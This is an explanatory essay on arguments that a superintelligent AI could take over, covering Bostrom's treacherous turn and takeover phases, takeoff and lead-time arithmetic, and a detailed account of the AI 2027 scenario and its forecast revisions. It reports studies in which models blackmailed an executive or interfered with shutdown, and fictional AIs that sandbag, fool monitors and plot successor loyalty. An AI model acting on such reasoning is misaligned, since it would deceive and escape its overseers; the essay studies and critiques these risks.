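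He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if any intelligent creature would find a human woman attractive. People who expect a superintelligence to be kind because wise people are kind may be making the same mistake.

The classic objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A superintelligence would presumably discover them, and might then feel bound to act on them. Bostrom first cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent could have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares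 about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and such a man could plan brilliantly even though he may be irrational.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to his critics rely on stable final goals that override everything else. People rarely have goals like that, and it is unclear whether trained AI systems would.

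Orthogonality is probably the safest of the five premises because it is such a modest claim. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but we can't infer from it which goals are likely. Bostrom notes that a combination of goals and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to build.

### Survival and resources

Suppose an AI's task has a 90% chance of getting done if the AI keeps running and a 10% chance if someone switches it off. Avoiding shutdown raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points, so the AI has a reason to avoid it even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom calls aims like this convergent instrumental values, because they are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote the pioneering papers on the subject, called them "drives". Bostrom finds that term misleading because an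 agent can pursue such an aim without feeling an urge to, just as most people file a tax return only to avoid trouble.

An AI also has reason to protect its goals. If developers gave the sand-counting AI a new goal, it would count fewer grains in future, so the change would be a loss by its present standards. Bostrom considers this more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and needn't care which copy continues. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that nobody would otherwise trust in a deal, which might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this. An agent might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part would use more resources than its likely importance justifies.

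Resources are also useful for almost any goal. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing AI that hoards the world's resources to play better chess. Such a machine would endanger people even if it wasn't hostile to them, because they use resources it could use and might try to stop it.

The main weakness of this premise is that it assumes a determined agent with long-term goals. An AI whose goal ends on Friday has no reason to survive until Monday. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people and organisations pursue goals loosely and inconsistently, and that useful AI systems might do the same without becoming relentless maximisers.

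The usual reply is that customers will pay more for an AI that can run a project for months and work around obstacles, so developers have an incentive to build one. MIRI expects superintelligence to be strongly goal-oriented for similar reasons. This incentive makes persistent agents likely, but a company can want an AI that persists with a project without wanting one that resists being told to stop. Whether developers can get the persistence without the resistance depends on how well training works.

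### What training instils

Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A model rewarded when its code passes tests might come to aim at writing correct code, passing tests or pleasing whoever checks the tests. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with rocket science, where engineers can steer precisely towards unfamiliar destinations. He writes that AI companies are "still practicing alchemy" when they aim their systems at particular values. He also repeats the book's point that a failed space mission can be tried again with a few more years and hundreds of millions of dollars, while a failure to control superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

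Critics reply that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may inherit human-like values from it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that moral judgements are so common in the training data that models learn them early. Grace compares values with faces. Nobody could write an exact definition of a human face, yet image generators learned from examples to draw convincing faces, and their small errors do no harm. Perhaps an AI's approximation of human values would also be good enough.

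In 2012 Bostrom considered whether an AI could inherit human values, but he had in mind an AI copied from a human brain. He warned that the copying, or later enhancement, could corrupt the original values. Language models raise a further problem, because a model can learn what people value without adopting those values, just as a fraudster can understand honesty without being honest. Human writing is also full of ambition and deceit. After training models to imitate text, developers increasingly train them by trial and error, which rewards success at tasks even when a decent person would not have done them that way.

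Current models are generally helpful, which counts in favour of inheritance because it shows that training can produce a good approximation under ordinary conditions. The dispute is about unusual conditions, including those in which an AI could take power. Two studies from 2025 tested how models behave when their goals or continued operation are threatened.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. In the main experiment, the model learned that the firm's new direction conflicted with its assigned goal and that an executive planned to replace it. It also had compromising information about him. Although nobody had told the models to protect themselves, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1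 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, the models consistently refrained from blackmail.

The researchers had designed the situation so that harmful action was one of the few ways for a model to achieve its goal, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often deployed models would do this. They are especially hard to interpret because Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Recognising a test may have made it behave better, or it may have treated the "real" cases as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event.

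In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and told them they might be shut down before finishing. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, and one did so in 97% of runs. This looks like instrumental convergence, since the models were trying to finish their work. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about conflicting instructions could therefore explain much of the behaviour. Neither study found a model with a long-term plan, and both used models that are now more than a year old.

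### Cooperation until the AI can win

An AI with a goal its developers would forbid does best to behave well while they can still correct it. Bostrom calls the moment it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". If this is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, because an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one act alike until that moment. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* takes the idea furthest, arguing that because software doesn't age, the AI could stay helpful for longer than people usually plan ahead and let them grow dependent on it.

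Waiting is also risky, because the developers may retrain or replace the AI, and a rival AI may win first. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance in a year. If it has a 70% chance of still being in operation then, with the same goals, waiting gives it a 42% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If its developers replace nine in ten models within the year, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. AI companies currently replace their models often, which makes early, clumsy attempts more likely than we would expect if we pictured the AI as a patient schemer. An AI might still wait if it expected its successor to share its goals, because the successor could then carry on the plan.

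Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds that an AI might turn on its creators without aiming to rule the world. It may only seek more autonomy, or protection from a takeover by a stronger AI. He therefore defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An early attempt to gain control might serve as a warning, but an AI with that much power could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

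### How the takeover might unfold

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his four-phase scenario. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI does most of the work of improving itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. It may gain several "superpowers", such as strategy, technological research and economic productivity. Bostrom reserves the word for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, frees itself from human control. The overt implementation phase begins when the AI no longer has any reason to hide, and by then people can't stop it.

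Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable in three chapters, "Realization", "Expansion" and "Ascension". Sable realizes that its aims differ from its developers', gains resources and influence, and only later far surpasses human ability. Along the way it spreads a disease that makes people turn to it for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't predicting these particular events. They claim that the most intelligent actor on Earth would have many ways to succeed that nobody else had thought of, much as a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner with moves the beginner can't predict.

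That reply protects the scenario from objections to its details, but it also makes the scenario hard to test. Chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, whereas an AI might start with almost none of the factories, weapons or legal authority, and even a superb plan would rely on incomplete knowledge of how people will react. The AI could make up for some of these disadvantages by working through human allies. Kokotajlo notes that in Spain's conquests in the Americas, a few hundred soldiers defeated empires of millions with the help of local rebels. He suggests that an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

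### Local or economy-wide growth

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected the growth in ability to be concentrated in one project. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have broadly the same design, yet only humans came to dominate the planet. A similarly small change in an AI's design, followed by self-improvement, might make one system far more capable than any other.

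The economist Robin Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because other people copied the innovations or bought the products. He thought AI progress also consists of many small improvements, which companies will trade and imitate. Hanson had worked on AI for nine years, and *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) quotes him as saying he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference".

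The history since then partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The transformer was an architecture choice that made a huge difference, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But its inventors published it and their rivals adopted it, as Hanson would have predicted, and progress since has relied heavily on larger computers and many smaller improvements. The question now is whether the leading companies will keep sharing. Hoffman notes in *Paths to singleton* that a project can spread its advantage without publishing anything. If it rents out its AI, rivals with enough money can use it to build their own. If its methods leak, rivals can copy them faster than the leader can develop new ones. A company that used its best model only for its own research would keep rivals from renting it, but its methods might still leak.

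### The lead-time argument

Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage gives historical leads of a few months to a few years between the top project and the next. A fast takeoff can turn an ordinary lead into an extraordinary one. If two projects follow the same path and one is a fixed time behind, then

gap in today's progress = lead time × speed-up

A three-month lead at ten times today's pace therefore equals 30 months, or 2.5 years, of today's progress. The last column of the table converts the gap into effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate now grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a 2.5-year gap is a factor of 10^2.5, or about 320.

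| Lead | Gap at 3 times today's pace | Gap at 10 times today's pace | Ratio of effective compute at 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 7 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 320 |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 100,000 |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 10 billion |

The bottom rows are extrapolations, and a ceiling on software progress could make them meaningless. Also, if a new model takes three months to build, a three-month lead is a lead of one generation, and its value depends on how much that generation improves on the last one.

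Measured leads range from about three months to almost two years. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a clearly better model for about a year. Epoch has measured how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In November 2024 it found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using its combined index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. Part of the drop may come from the change in method. Both figures also compare released models, and outsiders don't know how the leading companies' internal systems compare.

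A gap of 2.5 years could separate an assistant from a nearly autonomous researcher, since AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in only 16 months. But that lead might not be decisive. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that such an advantage is relative to everyone else's position. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. It might have lacked the will more than the means, though the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry.

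In a contribution to Grace's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be equivalent to $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world economy. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought the required jump was conceivable but unlikely.

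If productivity rose in proportion to effective compute, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years at today's pace. At ten times that pace it would take just under five months, which is still longer than three months. But a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase, which would take less than two and a half months at the faster pace. By this crude measure, the largest AI companies could pass a test that looked almost impossible for the small team Christiano had in mind.

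The calculation favors the leader because it assumes that the rest of the world makes no progress. Grace points out that before an AI project can drive its own progress, most of its improvement comes from outside, so others are probably improving nearly as fast. A rival three months behind would have gone through most of the same explosion. A hundredfold gain in research also doesn't give anyone a hundred times as many ships or power stations. One commenter on Grace's page replied that a project doesn't need half the world economy if it can overpower the most important armies or steal what it needs. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that states would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the reverse. His answer is convincing if governments notice in time, but a software explosion inside one laboratory would make that difficult.

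Grace's 2022 essay also questions whether greater intelligence is enough to take over the world. Companies already outperform any individual and pursue goals that don't quite match society's, but none has taken over. However, companies consist of people who can quit or inform the police, and they can't double their best staff overnight by copying them, while an AI would have neither limit.

### Conquest, trade and the singleton

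Even a much stronger AI might prefer trade to war. Hoffman explains that powerful people don't take everything from weaker ones because conquest is expensive and the most valuable resource is often the other person's skills, which a conqueror can't seize. Suppose a rival's assets are worth 100, of which 80 depends on the skill and cooperation of its people, and a war would cost 30. The conqueror would gain only the remaining 20 and lose 10 overall, so trade is better.

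An AI could change both numbers. It can copy itself, so it might run the captured factories and computers as well as their former owners did and keep the full 100. If it were far enough ahead, it might lose only 5 in the war instead of 30, which would make conquest worth 95. The argument for trade works well while AI systems still need people, but fails at about the point when takeover becomes a serious possibility.

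There are still ways to deter an attacker. Potential victims could agree to punish any AI that seizes resources, or arrange for their computers to become useless when captured. Rival states might sabotage a project before it got too far ahead. Hoffman also describes a bargain in which two AI systems merge their goals. If the weaker one holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger could agree to devote up to 30% of the total to the weaker one's goals. People could benefit from such a deal only if they could verify that the AI would honour it after they had lost all power to enforce it.

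If one AI did gain a decisive advantage, a singleton would be the natural result. Another superintelligence with different goals would be the greatest threat to the first AI's plans, so the first AI would have a strong reason to prevent one from arising, and the means to do it. Hoffman therefore treats the change from several powers to a singleton as one-way. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use its advantage to form a singleton. A human government might refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, while an AI with an enormous long-term goal might accept it. People who seize power also have to worry about disloyal followers, but an AI could rely on copies that share its goals.

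The copies are a weak point in the claim that a singleton would last. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. But copies that learn from different experiences might gradually diverge, and Takahashi's limit on the speed of signals would make it harder to keep distant copies in agreement. A singleton could use its power to check for such drift, so there is reason to doubt that it would last over very long periods, but little reason for people living under it to expect to see it end.

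### How the conditions combine

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, arrange the steps of this scenario in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear power plant or other complex system could fail. A catastrophe happens only if all six of the following conditions hold:

- It is possible for an AI to improve itself to superintelligence.
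- Someone builds a seed AI that can do so.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Following much of the literature on superintelligence, Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an AI is not a catastrophe in itself. They assign no probabilities because too little is known, but made-up numbers show how sensitive the chance of catastrophe is to the probability of each condition. If each of the six conditions had a 90% chance of holding, given those before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. With 50% for each, it would be below 2%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimates have varied almost as widely. MIRI quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20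 years and, on another occasion, as putting the existential risk above 50%.

The scenario is less fragile than its six requirements make it sound, because most of them can be met in several ways. For example, an AI could end up with unsafe goals because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake or an adversary interferes. If there were five independent ways to fail, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 41%. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four routes to a decisive advantage, so blocking one may not lower the total risk by much. In one route, people gradually hand over control because AI is so useful to the economy, and an AI that has gained power this way may later find a way to become far more powerful.

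The conditions also affect one another. A fast takeoff makes containment harder and leaves less time to correct the AI's goals, so it raises several of the probabilities. Barrett and Baum note that if developers build a seed AI early, slower hardware may make its takeoff more gradual and the AI easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals.

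## AI 2027: a race between companies and states

The argument for a takeover by a single AI doesn't explain why developers would keep developing an AI after seeing signs that it was misaligned. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation through a month-by-month story about two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. These races make stopping look more dangerous than continuing. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style.

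AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, has two endings. In one, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a committee of executives and officials keeps control of an aligned superintelligence. AI 2027 recommends neither. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent, which is also fictional.

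### From assistant to automated researcher

AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI helps with research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to "about 5x".

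| Date in the scenario | Leading system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved further | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research. It updates Agent-2 every day with new data, so that model never finishes training. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably copy itself onto outside servers and avoid detection, though the team can't tell from its tests whether it would try to. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use.

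Agent-3 comes from two breakthroughs. The first, "neuralese", lets a model pass long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing its thoughts as text. One fragment of text carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese could carry over 1,000 times more, but people can't read it. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model use a lot of computing power on a problem, keeps the best results, trains a new model to reach them quickly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo in a similar way.

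Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning it can do the programming of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need chips and the AI is weaker at "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate. AI 2027 thus accepts the bottlenecks that sceptics of an intelligence explosion emphasise, but still predicts very fast progress.

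By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute. In the race ending, the superhuman coder developed in March leads to a superhuman AI researcher in August, a far better one in November and general superintelligence in December.

### The theft and the arms race

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, because American export controls restrict its supply of chips. The government starts to consolidate the country's AI research around DeepCent and builds a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies also plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The agencies will probably get only one chance, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

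China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Its spies use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model's weights from each of some 25 servers, in pieces small enough to avoid a conspicuous jump in network traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

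The theft helps China only for a while. By August DeepCent is two months behind, and AI speeds up its algorithmic progress 10 times, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's speed, two months equals about four years of progress without AI. American officials therefore think a small lead could give a military advantage, and they draw up plans to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain and to bomb China's. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to the United States produce no agreement.

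### The vote on Agent-4

Agent-4, which appears in September, is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it reliably rewarded honesty only where the overseers could check it. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it.

Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when the monitoring system adds random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes for signs of deception inside the model also raise alarms, but such probes have been wrong before. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government joins the company's leaders in an Oversight Committee. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only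 two months behind.

In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. By December Agent-5 is advising the most powerful people in the government. This is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, though almost nobody notices.

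People could still switch Agent-5 off, so it doesn't attempt a coup. It persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States, and both countries put AI in charge of new industrial zones. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs, though people believe it will serve both nations. In mid-2030 people are in the way of its expanding factories, so it kills them with biological weapons.

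In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and several dozen outside experts help question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so it can't plot without people noticing. It is also less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 could have provided. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President makes the next five American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

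Researchers then try many training methods and read each model's reasoning to see what goals it has learned. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2, and by April a superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent, which can't slow down without falling further behind, builds a misaligned superintelligence. In July this AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House everything, while Chinese leaders hear only about a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030, a bloodless, AI-supported coup leads to elections in China, and countries join a world government that the United States controls under the United Nations' name.

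The Oversight Committee now has ten to twenty members, about half of them technology executives and half officials, including the President. Any change to the AI's rules needs the full committee's approval, and every member can read the others' conversations with the models. In AI 2027, some members are tempted to seize power through AI systems with secret loyalties, but they hold back partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them.

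Two committee members' votes separate the two endings, but the good one also requires Agent-4's copies to lie badly, rival companies to accept a merger, and researchers to solve alignment in about three months. Even then, almost everyone depends on the restraint of the small committee. In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the slowdown ending was harder to write because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

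### Trends, wargames and judgement

AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its forecast for the superhuman coder relies on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

In AI 2027, AI systems come to complete tasks that take a skilled person years. A steady doubling of task length every four months would not be enough. The six doublings between March 2025 and March 2027 would multiply the length by 64, so a system that began with one-hour tasks would reach 64 hours, or about eight working days. The doublings therefore have to keep getting faster. The forecast also depends on a judgment about what length of task would be enough to replace a company's programmers.

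*AI 2027* forecasts the steps after the superhuman coder by estimating how long people would need without AI, then dividing by the speed-up from AI. The speed-ups are largely judgement calls. According to the wiki page *ai 2027*, Alexander explained that the team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most answered "somewhat faster", and the team let these modest gains compound. The team says the advance from research engineer to superhuman at everything, which takes up the year 2027 in the story, could be up to five times faster or slower, a range from about ten weeks to five years.

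In AI 2027, the moves by governments and companies draw on about 25 wargames, in which participants played the main actors, and on comments from over 100 people. Wargames can uncover options that a lone writer would miss, but players who have come to explore an AI crisis may believe in one more readily than real officials would.

AI 2027 presents Agent-4's goals as speculative. It cites experiments in which models deceived their trainers, but notes that there is no consensus about what goals early AGI would have. Whether companies will adopt neuralese is also a guess, and no leading company was known to use it in 2025. AI 2027 says that if the AI systems that automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the story will be more optimistic.

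### Criticisms and replies

The timelines model has drawn detailed criticism, some of it from the authors' own collaborators. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped write the timelines forecast but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did. In July 2025 the authors moved their model's median a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a graph after finding that they had drawn its curve incorrectly. By August 2026 they had conceded the main criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating task lengths has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate.

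Other critics doubt that the physical world could change so quickly. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the *Guardian* that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete transformation of society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. *AI 2027* argues that because the United States builds about a million cars a month, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It describes this conversion as faster than any in history, but plausible because superintelligences would instruct each worker and track every delivery. It also cites the Second World War, when countries quickly converted car factories to make tanks and planes.

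The calculation falls well short of the scenario. In the slowdown ending, production is on course to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028, only a few months after the conversion starts. At one robot per car, that equals the output of every car factory in the country. Good instructions can speed up assembly, but new mines and machine tools take time to build. A slower build-out would delay the events of 2028 to 2030 much more than it would delay the loss of control in 2027, because Agent-5 gains its influence as an adviser, before it has large numbers of robots.

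The story's vividness invites distrust, because added details make a story feel more likely even though they make it less likely to come true. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, compared AI 2027 to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that writing down concrete events exposed gaps in their thinking, and that definite predictions let others check later who was right. They invited critics to write rival scenarios and planned to offer prizes for the best. They deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whatever their intentions, a reader in government could conclude either that the race is a mistake or that America should win it. Antena 3 notes that US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025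 while discussing the AI arms race with China.

### How the forecasts moved

The authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, based mainly on measures such as test scores and data centre construction. The leading AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction. The weakest result was for the speed-up in AI research, which drives the rest of the plot and was only 17% of what they had forecast.

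The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

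*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts again, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept up the fast trend in task length, and he reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a good part of the revision came from his judgement about a single model.

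| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 among the most likely years; Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 in the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029, Kokotajlo's estimate |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

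The latest revision was the most abrupt. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. METR's report on Anthropic then implied a speed-up of that size. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

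The figure of 1.7 agrees with METR's test-based estimate of 1.9 times if AI caused 80% of the increase. The five-month lead is less certain. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4, which OpenBrain passes around January 2027. This rough conversion gives a lead of about two months.

METR's wide range matters more. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast, and AI accounted for the same 80% of the gain, AI alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. That is roughly OpenBrain's speed-up in early 2026, so Anthropic would be well behind the scenario. If progress were three times as fast, AI's speed-up would be 2.6, about what OpenBrain achieves in March 2027.

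Lifland and colleagues compare several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher, which the scenario places in August 2027.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in test scores | July or December 2027 |
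| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company and several start from the same METR report. The February date also moves later when the model has to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Some methods may be too cautious because they leave out how automation would speed up later progress, while employees' reports may be too optimistic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions, and they have not settled why their earlier model was wrong. Naam's data from OpenAI show much slower gains, so one company's figures may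 not be typical.

The authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, in line with the "verified slowdown" between America and China that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July. They still expect China to be able to steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps its weights.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in Zvi's newsletter, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It criticises people who now expect superintelligence in 2027, as well as people who took the companies' own statements seriously only after METR's report. It adds that Paul Christiano, who once doubted that a single project could outgrow the world, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and is calling for a pause. Because small differences in how fast progress accelerates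 can shift the date a great deal, the post advises against any plan that depends on whether superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

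## A few people take power with obedient AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers solve alignment, and a committee of ten to twenty people ends up controlling the world's most powerful AI. An obedient AI could help such a group stay in power as readily as it could help them cure diseases. If they used it to overrule everyone else, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, with people rather than an AI in charge. Progress in alignment makes this scenario more feasible, because a group can't safely rule through an AI that pursues its own goals.

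### Power without accomplices

Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers in the elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed after three days.

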